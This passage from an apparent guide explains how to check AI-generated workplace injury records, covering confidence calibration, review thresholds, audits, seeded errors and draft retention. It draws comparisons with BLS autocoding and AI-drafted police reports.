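A classifier, a model that picks from a fixed list, calculates a probability for each option. For the packer's injury, it might give 0.91 to "cut", 0.06 to "puncture" and 0.03 to everything else. A chatbot does not normally give a probability for a whole answer. A user can ask for one, but the reply is also generated text and may not match how often the chatbot is right.

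Scores are calibrated if they match the share of outputs that are right, so 90 percent of the outputs that score 0.9 should be correct. To be useful for choosing which reports to check, scores also have to be lower for wrong outputs than for right ones. If a tool is right 70 percent of the time and gives every output a score of 0.7, its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for making that choice.

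A model can rank records well but be poorly calibrated. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, found this with police accounts of road crashes in Texas. They used Jev, a model that answers questions with probabilities and generates no text. On sixteen yes-or-no questions, such as whether a driver was tired or had used drugs, Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 4.8 percent, but people who read the accounts would have answered "yes" only 2.7 percent of the time. Adding up Jev's probabilities to estimate how common these crashes were would have overcounted them by about 80 percent.

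Rafe and Das corrected most of this by fitting a curve that converts raw scores into more accurate ones. They fitted it on half of the human-labelled accounts and tested it on the other half. The average gap between the score and the true rate fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.7. The labelling took each person about 3.4 hours, which is manageable for a safety department. They also ran two frontier language models on the same accounts, and only one was well calibrated without correction. A buyer therefore has to test the particular model, because models of the same type can differ in calibration.

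A tool may also be unable to give probabilities low enough for rare events. Jev gives its probabilities to two decimal places, and in 2.4 million answers it never gave zero. It flagged a pregnancy in about 0.1 percent of accounts, yet its lowest score for any account was 1 percent. A tool with the same limit could not give an accurate probability for an injury that occurs once in a thousand reports.

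### Setting the threshold on labelled cases

To set a threshold, a company needs past reports with known answers. A careful reviewer determines each answer from the original documents, without seeing the tool's answer. The company then runs the tool on the same reports, sorts the results by score, and counts how many errors lie above each possible threshold. It can then choose the lowest threshold that lets through no more errors than it is willing to accept.

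The old log is a poor source of answers because it contains errors. Rafe and Das measured how often Jev agreed, beyond chance, with two sources on whether drugs were involved in a crash. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Jev scored 0.48 against the boxes on the police form and 0.96 against people who had read the officer's account. Much of the gap arose because officers had described drugs in the account but left the box empty. Similarly, if a company's old log missed stapled wounds, a tool that correctly identified them would appear wrong.

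The company should choose the threshold using one half of the labelled reports and test it on the other. When dozens of thresholds are compared on a single set of reports, the best one looks best partly by chance, and it will usually do worse on the next set.

Small samples also limit what a company can claim. If a reviewer finds no errors among n reports above the threshold, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. With 60 error-free reports, the rate could still be about 5 percent, and it takes 300 to lower that limit to 1 percent. For a company with 600 reports a year, 300 is half the yearly total, and all of them would have to be above the threshold and free of errors.

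Overall accuracy is as poor a target here as it was for the Kentucky crashes. If one report in a hundred involves an amputated fingertip, a program that labels every report "no amputation" would meet a 95 percent target without anyone reading a report.

Rafe and Das avoid this by looking only at the records that the model flags. They found that a person needed to read 0.8 percent of these for at least 90 percent of the flags accepted without reading to be right. The share was this low because about 90 percent of Jev's flags were right before any review. Reading flagged records also cannot reveal the ones that the model failed to flag, and Jev missed roughly 8 percent of the cases that the human readers found.

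A missed case does more harm to an injury log than a false alarm, so the company should count the two kinds of error separately and set a stricter threshold for answers that would leave a case out.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores, which may be badly calibrated, into a list of possible answers. The list contains the correct answer with a guaranteed high probability, whichever classifier produced the scores (den Hengst, Blin and colleagues, 2025, *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*).

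The basic version works as follows:

1. Take labelled reports that the classifier did not see in training.
2. For each one, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the correct code from 1. A high result means that the correct code looked unlikely to the classifier.
3. Sort the results from low to high. With n reports and a permitted error rate of α, the cut-off is the result in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 199 reports and a permitted error rate of 5 percent, it is the 190th.
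4. For a new report, list every code whose result is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.90, so the list includes every code with a probability of at least 0.10. The classifier gave the packer's injury 0.91 for "cut" and 0.06 for "puncture", so the list has only "cut", and the tool can accept that code. If the classifier had given 0.55 to "cut" and 0.40 to "puncture", both would be on the list and a person would choose.

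Kumar, Senapati and colleagues (2025), in *An Uncertainty-aware Decision Support System*, applied a refined version of this method to US mining accidents. They accepted a code automatically if it was the only one on the list and sent the other accidents to people. Their main classifier listed the correct code for 95.1 percent of accidents. It listed only one code for 37 percent of accidents, and 96.1 percent of those codes were right. Out of 1,000 accidents, it would code about 370 automatically, about 14 of them wrongly, and people would have to code the other 630 or so.

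The guarantee is an average over all reports and can hide poor results for rare injuries. Suppose 950 of 1,000 reports describe common injuries and 50 describe rare ones. If the lists contain the correct code for 930 of the common injuries and 20 of the rare ones, the tool meets its 95 percent target but fails on 60 percent of the rare injuries, which may be the most serious. A company can calculate a separate cut-off for each type of injury, but only if it has enough labelled examples of each.

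The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same mix of cases as the labelled ones. A new clinic form, a new product for closing wounds or a new warehouse can break this assumption. The tool will still give short, confident lists, and nothing in the method warns the user that the guarantee no longer holds. Kumar and colleagues say that their system needs retraining before anyone uses it in another sector. Yapi and colleagues saw performance drop on one private company's accident reports, which supports this advice.

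### Twelve years of automatic coding at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The longest-running official example is probably the US Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses to estimate how many people are hurt at work and how. Employers send in more than 200,000 descriptions a year from their OSHA forms. BLS assigns each one codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, the source (the knife, in the packer's case), and any secondary source.

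Until 2014, people assigned all the codes. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) reports that coding by hand took a lot of time and that coders in different regions were inconsistent. BLS trained a program on narratives that its staff had already coded, and at first used it only for review. The program now picks the most likely code and assigns it if its confidence is above a set threshold. Staff assign the rest. The table shows the percentage of codes that the program assigned, from BLS's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025).

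| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Body part | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 75 | 70 | 68 | 14 | 25 |
| 2019 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 73 | 71 |
| 2020 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 66 | 50 |
| 2022 | 83 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 92 |
| 2023 | 89 | 72 | 82 | 81 | 84 |

BLS started with a single type of code and took five years to extend the program to all six. The automatic share fell in 2020 because BLS chose to send every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to people. COVID-19 was new, so there were no past cases to train the program on. Once staff had coded enough of them, BLS added them to the training data and the automatic share rose again.

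The program's share of injury codes fell again in 2023, when BLS moved to a new version of the injury classification. BLS does not explain the drop, but the new version is a likely cause. Occupation codes belong to a different classification, and the share of them assigned automatically rose that year.

The best public comparison with human coders is old. In *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, Measure (2017) used 1,000 cases from 2011 to test a neural network he had built for BLS. Three experts in different regions coded each case without seeing the original codes, and the national office resolved their disagreements. He treated the resulting codes as correct and compared them with the network's codes and with those BLS had assigned by hand in 2011.

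The network's codes were right more often than the original human codes for events (70 percent against 52), sources (76 against 63), occupations (79 against 68), natures (91 against 80) and body parts (92 against 84). Measure estimated that the network made 39 percent fewer errors overall than the manual process, even though that process included automatic consistency checks and review by state and national offices.

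A program can do better than the people whose work it learned from, probably because human mistakes vary from coder to coder, so over a million examples the program mostly learns what the coders had in common. The task is also ambiguous. Pairs of the experts agreed on only 70.4 percent of codes on average, and a job title such as "firefighter/paramedic" has two reasonable codes. The network was much less accurate on rare codes than it was overall, although people did worse on them too.

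In 2021, BLS replaced that network with an existing language model that it trained further on injury cases. The Department of Labor lists the program as deployed and says it lets staff concentrate on "complex or uncertain cases". BLS's table ends with the 2023 survey year, so it does not show whether the automatic share has recovered since then.

As of 2026, the same program also codes records that employers send to OSHA through its online portal. The National Demolition Association's *OSHA Releases 2023 Injury and Illness Data with Standardized Codes* (2025) reports on the first release, in December 2025. OSHA has since added codes to the 2024 data, and its *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Case Detail Data Dictionary* (2026) says that codes for 2025 should follow by January 2027. If the packer's employer must submit case details, the program will therefore classify the packer's injury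 from what the employer, or the employer's own model, wrote on Form 301.

OSHA publishes only the first two digits of each injury code. This is a sensible precaution, because in Measure's test the network's accuracy on events was 70 percent for full codes and 87 percent for two digits. A separate program assigns the occupation codes, and OSHA publishes a probability with each one but does not validate the output. Anyone using the data can leave out doubtful occupation codes, but not doubtful injury codes, because those come without a probability.

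### Why a statistic can tolerate more errors than a log

Some errors cancel out in a statistic. Suppose a program files 300 cuts as punctures and 280 punctures as cuts. It has made 580 mistakes, but the total for cuts is only 20 too low. Someone who wants to know whether cuts are becoming more common can still use that total.

Each entry in an employer's log is about a particular person, so errors in different entries do not cancel out. If one entry omits the packer's lifting restriction and another lists a restriction that a forklift driver never had, both entries are wrong even though the yearly total is correct.

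BLS also starts from cases that employers have already recorded. If a case gets the wrong code, the injury goes in the wrong category but is still counted. Neither BLS nor OSHA can code an injury that an employer's tool left off the log. BLS contacts many employers to clarify or correct what they sent, whereas OSHA publishes most of the data it receives with minimal review.

Even a statistic will be wrong if the errors all go in one direction. Suppose 10,050 reports include 50 amputations, and a program correctly identifies all 50 but wrongly counts one percent of the other reports as amputations. The published total would be 150, three times the true number, even though the program classified about 99 percent of the reports correctly.

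### Confident answers about unfamiliar accidents

A classifier for highway construction made a similar mistake in a recent study. Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, used 102,922 severe injury reports that employers sent to OSHA between 2015 and 2025, which people had already coded with the classification that BLS uses. They trained a small neural network for each of six fields and tested the networks on 15,439 reports held back from training.

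The networks' first choice was right for 69 percent of sources, 75 percent of events, 82 percent of natures and 84 percent of body parts. The correct code was among the top three 88 to 98 percent of the time. A yes-or-no network for amputation was right in 98.9 percent of reports, with an average confidence of 0.99. Given these figures, a company might reasonably have accepted the amputation network's answers without individual review.

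The researchers then ran the same networks on 1,197 OSHA reports of deaths in highway construction. The training reports had included no deaths. One researcher labelled 100 of the new reports without seeing the networks' output and found no amputations, but the network predicted an amputation in 39 of those 100.

The researchers also wanted a single score for how well a report's text allowed the networks to code it. For each of the four main fields they calculated

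determinacy = 1 − H(p) ÷ log C, where H(p) = −Σ p log p

Here, p stands for the probabilities that the network gives to the C possible codes. Determinacy is 1 if the network puts all its probability on a single code and 0 if it spreads it evenly. The quality score is the average determinacy over the four fields. The formula doesn't use the correct code, so a network that is completely certain of a wrong code gets the maximum score. Smetana and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that a high score essentially means "the model has committed".

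The average quality score was 0.812 on the familiar reports and 0.811 on the deaths, so anyone watching only that number would have missed large changes in the networks' output. The score leaves out the amputation field and could not have directly reflected the 39 false amputations. It stayed level because rises and falls in the fields it does include roughly cancelled out. Average determinacy for the event rose from 0.82 to 0.98, while accuracy appears to have fallen, from 75 percent on the familiar reports to 54 percent agreement with the researcher's labels. Determinacy for the nature of the injury fell by about half, mostly because the networks often chose "nonclassifiable", which the researchers count as zero.

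Other summaries of the same score would have given some warning. On the unfamiliar reports, the median fell from 0.83 to 0.75, and the share that scored at least 0.9 rose from 20 to 42 percent. With a threshold of 0.9, a company would have sent a smaller share of the unfamiliar reports to people than of the familiar ones, although the threshold is meant to send a larger share.

Confidence scores still have some use. On the familiar reports, the networks were less confident about the fields they got wrong more often, and the researchers call the networks' probabilities on those reports roughly calibrated. The researchers recommend showing a person the top three codes and letting that person choose. This is a good compromise for closed cases, because choosing from three codes is much quicker than searching a list of 79.

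Smetana and colleagues compared their networks with four small, cheap language models and turned off reasoning where they could. The best, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, matched the researcher's answers 62 percent of the time across the six fields, compared with 57 percent for the networks. It predicted no amputations in the 100 reports, so on that field it did no better than a program that always outputs "no". GPT-4o mini was right about amputation in only 21 of the reports.

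Larger models may do better. In the Texas study, which came out a month later, one of the two frontier models was clearly more accurate than Jev and the other was about the same. But these models answered fairly simple questions about one kind of report, so the result is weak evidence of how reliable their confidence would be on unfamiliar kinds of accidents.

### A thousand reports

Suppose a company has 1,000 reports, 50 of which contain a material error, and fully checking each one takes 12 minutes. The company reviews only the 200 reports with the lowest confidence scores, which contain 35 of the errors. The other 15 errors are in the 800 reports that nobody reads.

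| Who reads what | Catch rate | Hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 reports | 60% | 200 | 20 |
| 200 chosen at random | 60% | 40 | 44 |
| 200 least confident | 60% | 40 | 29 |
| 200 least confident | 80% | 40 | 22 |
| 200 least confident | 100% | 40 | 15 |

If E is the total number of errors, s the share of them in the queue and c the catch rate, the number left is

E × (1 − s × c)

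If 35 of the 50 errors are in the queue, s is 0.7. Full review leaves 20 errors, so to match it, the reviewer of the smaller queue would have to catch 30 of those 35, or 86 percent. Even a reviewer who caught all 35 would leave the 15 errors outside the queue.

The smaller queue saves 160 hours and leaves nine more errors at the same catch rate, so full review takes about 18 more hours for each extra error it catches. If an escaped error takes 10 hours to sort out, as *Counting the Bandages* assumes, the smaller queue saves time overall. That calculation is reasonable for codes in an internal database, but it is a bad way to decide about nine injured workers whose cases may be missing from the log.

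The smaller queue looks even better if the company has only 40 hours for review. Reviewing all 1,000 reports would leave 2.4 minutes for each, which is not enough time to read the originals. At that speed, the reviewer would have to catch 42 percent of the errors to match the number she catches when she spends 12 minutes on each of the 200 reports in the smaller queue.

The catch rate could plausibly rise from 60 to 80 percent, but this is not guaranteed. Errors are more common in the smaller queue, at 17.5 percent instead of 5 percent, so the reviewer has more reason to look for them, and the company could give her some of the saved time to review the remaining records. But it should not assume the higher figure until it has measured the catch rate with seeded errors.

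The share of errors in the queue matters just as much. If the 200 least confident reports held only 20 of the 50 errors, a reviewer with a 60 percent catch rate would leave 38. The company can measure this share on its labelled reports, but it should measure it separately for omissions. Suppose a model has reduced the packer's paperwork to "wound cleaned and dressed". A classifier that reads only that line will probably be very confident that the packer had first aid, because the line clearly describes first aid. So the errors that take cases off the log may be the ones with the highest confidence scores.

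### Cases that go to a person whatever the score

Some reports should go to a person even if the tool is certain about them:

- any report that mentions a death, a hospital, an amputation or an eye injury, because of the 8-hour and 24-hour deadlines;
- any report that mentions a clinic, a prescription, stitches, staples, glue, time off or a change of duties, because these facts can make a case recordable;
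- any injury report that does not say what treatment the worker received or whether anyone restricted the work;
- any report in which two documents disagree, or which the worker disputes;
- any possible privacy case;
- anything that the labelled reports did not cover, such as a new site, language, clinic form or type of injury;
- any draft that will become an entry on the log or a Form 301.

The company should apply these rules before it looks at the scores. Ordinary software can handle most of them with a word search, much as BLS did with "covid" and "corona".

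Such rules can find errors that the scores miss. Suppose they pick out 100 of the 800 reports that would otherwise go unread, and those 100 contain 10 of the 15 errors in the 800. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors would find six of them in another 20 hours of work, reducing the errors left from 29 to 23. A random 100 of the 800 would contain only about two errors.

Under these rules, the threshold applies mostly to near misses in which nobody was hurt and to internal codes for closed cases. A company with few of these will save little by setting a threshold, and may not find it worth labelling several hundred reports.

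A threshold also applies only to the model version it was chosen for. After an update, a score of 0.9 may not mean the same thing, even if the new model is more accurate. As with any new tool, a person should then review every report until the company has run the new version on its labelled cases and chosen a new threshold.

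## Auditing the log after launch and correcting it

A reviewer's corrections show only the errors she caught. To find the ones she missed, someone has to check records after she approves them and look for injuries that should be on the log but were never entered.

### Where to draw the sample

A random sample of log entries is a natural starting point for an audit. It can reveal wrong day counts, ticks in the wrong column and invented details such as gloves, but not cases missing from the log. To find those, auditors also have to check reports that somebody judged not recordable and lists that other people keep for other purposes.

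| Where to look | Missing cases it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reports judged not recordable | Cases whose draft lost a deciding fact | Injuries that nobody reported |
| First-aid notes | Small injuries that later got worse | Workers who went straight to a clinic |
| Clinic bills | Stitches, staples and prescriptions | Visits that an agency or the worker paid for |
| Compensation claims | Injuries that the worker reported late, or only to the insurer | Workers who never claimed |
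| Absence records | Days off after an accident | Restricted work, and workers who carried on regardless |

The auditor works from the list to the log, taking a line from a clinic's bill, finding the worker and the date, and looking first for an incident report and then for a log entry. Matching on the person and the date works best, because a clinic and a supervisor may describe the same injury quite differently. An unmatched line is only a lead, because the bill may be for an X-ray that found nothing.

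No single list is enough to catch every case. If the clinic sends the packer's paperwork to the staffing agency and the packer keeps working, the case will appear only in the agency's files, not in the warehouse's clinic bills or absence records.

Absence records also include illnesses unrelated to work, so the personnel department can pass on only the names and absence dates of workers who gave an injury as the reason.

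An employer with a few hundred clinic bills a year can check all of them. Sampling is needed only for longer lists. It makes sense to sample more heavily from the reports judged not recordable, because a mistake there removes a case from the log, but the auditor should then calculate a separate error rate for each group. She should audit monthly, because if she waits for the year-end review in January, the same fault could go uncorrected for eleven months.

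### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor draws 300 approved records at random, compares each with its originals, and finds no errors. If a share p of all the records were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be

(1 − p)^300

The chance of finding no errors in 300 records falls to 5 percent when p, the share of records that are wrong, is about 1 percent. If she finds none, she can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of the records are wrong. The 3/n rule for setting thresholds gives the same limit. In a database of 10,000 records, up to about 100 could still be wrong. If she finds one error among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent.

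A smaller company gets a better result from the same work. If it has only 600 reports, a sample of 300 covers half of them. If there were five errors in the 600, the chance that all five would be in the unread half is about 3 percent, so a sample with no errors means there are probably no more than four in total.

Both results hold only if the auditor notices every error in the records she draws. If she catches only 70 percent of errors and finds none in a sample of 300 from a large database, the limit is about 1.4 percent.

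### Seeded errors

To find out how many errors reviewers catch, a company can plant some. Suppose it puts 20 seeded errors into a batch of drafts and the reviewers find 14, a catch rate of 70 percent. In the same batch, they also find 35 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the number of real errors was about

35 ÷ 0.7 = 50

and about 15 remain.

An estimate based on twenty seeds is rough. Finding 14 of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate of about 48 to 85 percent, so between 6 and 38 errors could remain. A company can narrow the range by using more seeds or combining several months of results.

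The estimate also depends on the seeds being as hard to find as the real errors. If reviewers catch 70 percent of the seeds but only half of the real errors, then 35 real errors remain, not 15. It is best to draw the seeds from errors that earlier audits found, in roughly the same proportions. If half of those errors were omissions, half of the seeds should be too, such as a draft that leaves out the staples.

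A similar-looking feature in police software serves another purpose. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells Draft One, a tool that drafts police reports from the cameras' audio. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), a department can have the tool insert "obvious errors", such as a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and the officer must remove the errors before submitting the report. WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* describes a demonstration in Warren, Michigan, in which the planted sentence gave a suspect an alibi involving a time loop.

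An officer who skims the text can delete the planted errors, such as the squirrels, without checking any facts against the recording. The software also blocks the report until every planted error is gone, so the department can't tell how many errors officers would have missed. Planting errors can still help keep officers from approving reports they haven't read, but it doesn't measure what share of errors they catch.

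Draft One can also require officers to change between 10 and 40 percent of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, which illustrates why a company shouldn't set a target for edits.

The safest seeds for an injury log are copies of closed cases with new names and dates, because an error planted in a live case could delay a real entry. Reviewers should know that the queue contains seeds but not which drafts are seeds. Someone outside the review team keeps the list of seeds, and the software must block every draft on that list from being filed.

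The company should spread the seeds over the year, since people may check less as they get used to a tool. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* reports that Eric Atstupenas, general counsel to the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, gave police chiefs this warning at a conference. An officer may check the first few drafts against every note and recording, but may stop reading closely after dozens that seem accurate. This is a lawyer's opinion rather than a measured result, but a company can test it by comparing its catch rates in March and November.

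### Two reviewers and the errors neither found

The third calculation needs no planted errors. Two people check the same records separately. One finds 20 errors and the other 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer therefore found half of the first reviewer's errors. If he also found half of all the errors, his 15 are half of the total:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different errors (20 + 15 − 10), so about five are still there. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in the next catch.

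The calculation assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If both start from the same draft, they will tend to miss the same things. Suppose the records also contain 10 omissions that neither reviewer notices, because the draft reads smoothly and neither opens the clinic's note. Their counts would stay the same and the formula would still give 30, but the records would contain 40 errors, 15 of them unseen. The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on dates and the other on treatments, they will find few errors in common even if together they find nearly all of them.

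The second reviewer should not see the draft. They should read only the original documents, write down the treatment, days away from work, any work restrictions and the cause, and then compare their answers with the approved record.

A company can use the same arithmetic to estimate how many injuries are missing from the log. If the log has 12 cases, the clinic's bills show nine that meet OSHA's criteria, and six are on both, the estimated total is about 18. The two lists contain 15 different cases, so about three are on neither. The estimate is probably too low, because a worker who tells the supervisor about an injury is also more likely to go to the company's clinic. The packer who told nobody about the staples would be on neither list.

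### What the audit trail must hold

These calculations tell a company how many errors there are but not where they came from. If the packer's record lacks the staples, the model may have dropped them, the reviewer may have deleted them, or someone may have shortened the description two months later. The company needs an audit trail with at least six things:

- the original accounts from the worker, the supervisor and the clinic;
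- the version of the model, and of the prompt (the instructions that the tool gives it);
- the first draft, before anyone changed it;
- every later edit, and who or what made it;
- the person who approved the entry;
- the time of each step.

The times show the order of events, which can reveal a problem that isn't visible in the finished record. Draft One logs the incident type an officer enters, so a department can see if an officer was blocked from using the software for a felony and then changed the charge level to get a draft. The equivalent in an injury log would be a reviewer changing "staples" to "bandage" a minute after the rules engine returned "record this case".

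### What happened to the first drafts of police reports

Police reports drafted by a model are a useful comparison because an officer signs them and a court may rely on them long afterwards. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, investigated Draft One, a tool that drafts police reports, in July 2025. It found that the tool saved neither the first draft nor later versions. If an officer copied the text into another company's records system, the draft disappeared when the browser window closed. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed an acknowledgement, but not which words the model had written.

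An Axon product manager had said at a roundtable that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they could not list the reports officers had written with the tool. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports, but only because each contained a disclosure that staff could search for.

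In *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon defends not saving drafts by saying that police have traditionally kept only the final, approved report. Another Axon representative pointed out that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every draft. EFF replied that a word processor records one person's thinking, while a Draft One report comes partly from a company's software. EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, but its reply is convincing, because a department without first drafts can't count how often officers correct the model or see whether its mistakes follow a pattern.

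The finished text probably won't show who wrote what either. Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* (2026) describes a study in which 92 senior officers tried to pick out the reports written with AI and did no better than chance, but rated those reports as less accurate on average.

California's SB 524 added section 13663 to the state Penal Code, effective 1 January 2026. A police report that AI wrote in whole or in part must name the program and state prominently that AI was used. The officer must sign to verify that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used to produce the report.

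Axon then announced an option, due in December 2025, to keep first drafts. The table compares the law and that option with what an injury log needs.

| Injury log needs | California's law | Draft One, with the option on |
|---|---|---|
| Original accounts | Identify the footage | Identifies the recordings, but does not store what the officer typed or dictated for the draft |
| Model and prompt version | Name the program only | Not among the listed log details |
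| First draft | Keep as long as the report | Kept, but some settings can delete it earlier |
| Later edits | Not required | Not kept |
| Approver | Officer's signature | Typed name, with the full text of the statement |
| Time of each step | Not required | Usage reports can be filtered by date |

Axon's option to store drafts is off by default so that a department can update its policies first. If a department links drafts to its rules for keeping recordings, the software deletes a draft once all the recordings behind it are gone. Axon warns departments not to use this setting if they must keep reports longer than recordings. A company setting up an injury tool could make the same mistake by deleting drafts after one year when it must keep the log for five.

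According to EFF, Utah requires a disclaimer and the officer's certification that they checked the report, which is less than California requires. Connecticut's chief prosecutor suspended the use of AI to write criminal reports until agencies could test the software and agree on rules, as Mahony reports in *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software*. Public defenders there had proposed that police keep every draft, which would let examiners see how errors were corrected. The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* found no consistent national framework for police use of AI in July 2026.

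In two recent Arizona cases, a report disclosed the use of AI but the original account was missing. In the first, a state trooper's report on a drunk-driving arrest carried a notice that an AI tool called Truleo had helped write it, and that everything in it came from the officer's own account. That account was not in the file. Court commissioner Daniel Fenzel wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether the officer or the AI had written the allegations. He found no probable cause and released the suspect, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*.

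The second case followed an arrest in Gilbert on 12 November 2026 and involved a report from Draft One. Fenzel rejected the felony charge because the report did not show a fear of imminent injury. He accepted the other charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he did not know how much the AI had contributed. Gilbert's police say they know of no other commissioner in the county who has done this, so the practice may be his alone.

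Two days before the Gilbert arrest, the county attorney's office sent police agencies a draft of a longer disclosure, in which the officer states that AI helped only with grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity. This may satisfy a commissioner who wants to know more, but it still relies on the officer's word alone. An employer that has to defend the packer's entry to an inspector would do better to produce the packer's own account, the first draft and the changes.

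### Data integrity in medicines manufacturing

Medicines manufacturers have worked under stricter rules for decades. Their inspectors sum up the principles of data integrity as ALCOA, meaning that a record should be attributable (anyone can tell who made each entry), legible, contemporaneous (each entry was made when the work happened), original and accurate.

In the United States, Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records at companies that the FDA regulates. It requires secure, computer-generated audit trails with a time-stamped entry whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier information, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record.

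These rules are a good test of how a company keeps its injury log, although they do not apply to such logs. Entries made under a shared "Safety Team" login are not attributable to a specific person. A summary that a model writes six days after the accident is neither original nor contemporaneous, so it can't replace the packer's own words. An invented "9:00 a.m." is not accurate, even if it happens to be close. Full pharmaceutical controls would be excessive for a warehouse with 14 injuries a year, but it can at least give every user a separate login and switch on the change history that many ordinary record systems already have.

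### Should a company keep its drafts?

Employers have reasons not to keep drafts. A draft may contain medical details that the final record leaves out, or the name of a worker in a privacy case, and every extra copy adds to the risk of a leak. In Europe, an employer must also justify how long it keeps personal data.

Lawyers worry more about disclosure. Speakers at a 2026 meeting of workplace safety lawyers warned that an employer may have to hand over AI-analysed video and data in an OSHA inspection or a lawsuit, and that OSHA could use them to issue more citations, according to Mondaq. Their warning was about cameras and data on workers' conduct, but stored drafts could create similar legal risks. If a first draft mentions staples and the final form does not, a lawyer for the packer will ask who removed that detail. An early draft may also wrongly say that the packer ignored a safety rule.

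The company can address the privacy objection by storing the drafts in the restricted folder that already holds the clinic's pages, which usually contain more private information than any draft. It can limit who may open the drafts and delete them when the record's retention period ends. It needs to keep only the first draft, each approved version and the changes between them, not every keystroke.

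Drafts can hurt an employer if they are disclosed in court. But the most damaging draft is one that was correct until someone introduced an error, and a company should want to know about that itself. A wrong draft that a reviewer corrected is evidence that the review works. Without drafts, the company can't show this or tell whether the model, the clerk or the manager caused an error. A court can also penalize the company for deleting drafts after a dispute has begun.

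In a sensible compromise, California requires police agencies to keep the first draft but does not count it as the officer's statement. Employers have no such protection for injury records, so they should clearly label each draft as the model's unreviewed output. The case for keeping drafts is stronger for anything that goes into the log or Form 301, but there is no need to keep drafts of a reworded memo.

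### When the audit finds an error

Suppose in September the auditor compares the clinic's bills with the log and finds that the packer's case is missing. The company adds the case to the log. If the case had been logged with the wrong description or outcome, section 1904.33 in eCFR would require the company to remove or line out the old entry and enter the new information. Lining out is better because a reader can see what changed. Updating Form 301 is optional, but the company should also correct any material error on it, since the packer or an inspector may read it.

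The auditor next looks for the cause and for other cases. She sees in the audit trail that the clinic's note mentioned staples, that the first draft did not, and that the reviewer approved that draft after 40 seconds. She also sees that the company changed the prompt on 2 February to ask for shorter descriptions. She therefore needs to check every report since that date, starting with those whose clinic notes mention staples, stitches, glue or a restriction. If 180 reports have used the new prompt and 20 of them have such notes, she can read all 20 in an afternoon. Without the version and date of the prompt, she would have to search the whole year.

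She should also find out why the reviewer missed the error. If the reviewer had thirty reports to approve that day, a better prompt will not prevent the next one.

The executive who certifies the summary needs to know how many entries were wrong, what caused the errors and what the company has changed. The certification depends on this information about the process, so the company should not wait until January to share it. If the company finds the errors after the executive has signed, section 1904.33 does not require a new summary. But if the old one is still posted and its totals are wrong, replacing it takes little effort.

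The company then decides whether to send OSHA corrected data. Before the 2 March deadline, it submits the corrected figures. After that, the choice is less clear because the rule on updating has no provision for data already sent. A correction is worth making if the number of cases or their classification has changed, because OSHA uses the summaries to choose sites for inspection. A change to only the injury code, such as for a cut finger, is less urgent. The company should ask OSHA whether the portal still accepts changes for that year and keep a record of the answer.

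The risk of a penalty gives employers little reason to audit and correct the log. GAO reports that from mid-December 2017 to September 2019, OSHA cited only 255 employers for failing to submit any data.

### Setting a limit in advance

Some errors call for suspending the tool, and the company should decide which ones before it starts. Once a department depends on a tool, there will always be a reason to give it another month. These limits would suit an employer with several hundred reports a year:

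- after one missed death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye, suspend the tool at once for all first reports;
- after two missing cases with the same cause, suspend it for that kind of case until someone has fixed the cause;
- after four material errors in a monthly sample of 50 approved records, suspend it for all official records.

The limit of four errors assumes that the company tolerates material errors in 2 percent of approved records. A monthly sample of 50 would then contain one error on average, and would contain four or more by chance about once in five years. If the true rate rose to 8 percent, the sample would reach the limit in 57 percent of months, so the company would probably notice within two months. A limit of two errors would detect the higher rate sooner, but it would also stop a tool with a tolerable error rate in about one month out of four.

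The seven-day deadline for recording a case still applies while the tool is suspended, so someone must know how to fill in Form 301 from the original documents. The company can practise this for one day each quarter. It should also name the person who can switch the tool back on, preferably not the manager who bought it, and require the tool to first pass a test, without errors, on the cases that caused the suspension.

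### When the vendor changes the model

A clean audit in September is little evidence about a model the vendor installs in October. The contract should require the vendor to give notice of any change, with a version number, and to let the company stay on the old version while it tests the new one. Changes to the prompt need the same test, including those the company makes itself.

Past cases are the best test material. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an Australian test of Draft One on an old case. According to the tool's draft, someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the body-camera footage she said there were no threats. The officer found the error because the recording was still available to compare with the draft.

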